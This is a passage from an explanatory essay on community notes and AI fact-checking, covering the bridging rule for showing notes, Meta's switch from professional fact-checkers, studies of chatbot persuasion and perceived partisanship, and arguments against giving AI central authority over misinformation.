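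Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and 900 raters from one camp (v = 1) and 100 from the other (v = −1) rate two notes. If everyone in the large camp finds the first note helpful and everyone in the small camp finds it unhelpful, h is 0.1 and w is 0.5, so the note stays hidden even though 90% of raters found it helpful. If the second note's ratings average 0.9 in the large camp and 0.8 in the small one, h is 0.45 and the note appears.

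Agreement like this is good evidence when the two camps would probably make opposite mistakes, but weaker when they want the same thing. If both parties in the town hope to avoid paying for a new plant, both may welcome a note saying the old one is safe.

The rule also leaves many posts without a note. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would replace its US fact-checkers with notes like X's. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, although they included two right-leaning outlets, Check Your Fact and The Dispatch. By September, contributors had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 900 of them (6%). The *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler proposed 65 notes over four months, and Meta published three. These figures don't measure whether users trusted the notes more than the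 old labels.

Notes don't remove the need for professionals either. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that users rate notes that cite unbiased sources as more helpful, and many notes on X cite professional fact-checkers. If those organisations close because Meta no longer pays them, the people who write notes will have less to cite.

### AI as a fact-checker

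An AI system might seem neutral to people who distrust journalists and officials. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which people learned as much about political issues from a chatbot as from a web search, even when researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

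But people may come to see AI systems as partisan too. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand studied fact-checks on X by Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and by the AI search company Perplexity. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats to ask Perplexity. In an experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok.

An AI system can also persuade people of something false. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found in 2024 that people believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly labeled them false. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact recently found 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about false claims circulating online.

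*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against giving AI systems central authority to decide what counts as misinformation. Designers can't know that a system is reliable unless they know that the claims it flags are false, and to know that, they already need a reliable way of identifying false claims. Relying on expert consensus doesn't solve this, because someone must decide which consensus counts. The paper argues instead for many human intermediaries, such as newspapers, podcasts and campaign groups, that speak for different parts of the public and challenge one another, with AI systems as one more participant.

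The paper admits that this has a "symmetry problem", because bad intermediaries can win trust in the same ways as good ones. It argues that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending otherwise is worse than admitting it. People in an echo chamber would also hear the challenges to their favourite podcast without believing them.

Checking does least to reassure people who distrust the checkers when nobody can settle the question independently. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to ask leading AI systems the same questions every day and publish how accurate and balanced their answers are. This won't reassure somebody who thinks Full Fact is biased, because its staff will judge the answers. A test that scored AI systems on forecasts, such as next month's unemployment figure or which water mains will burst this winter, would depend much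 less on whom people trust.
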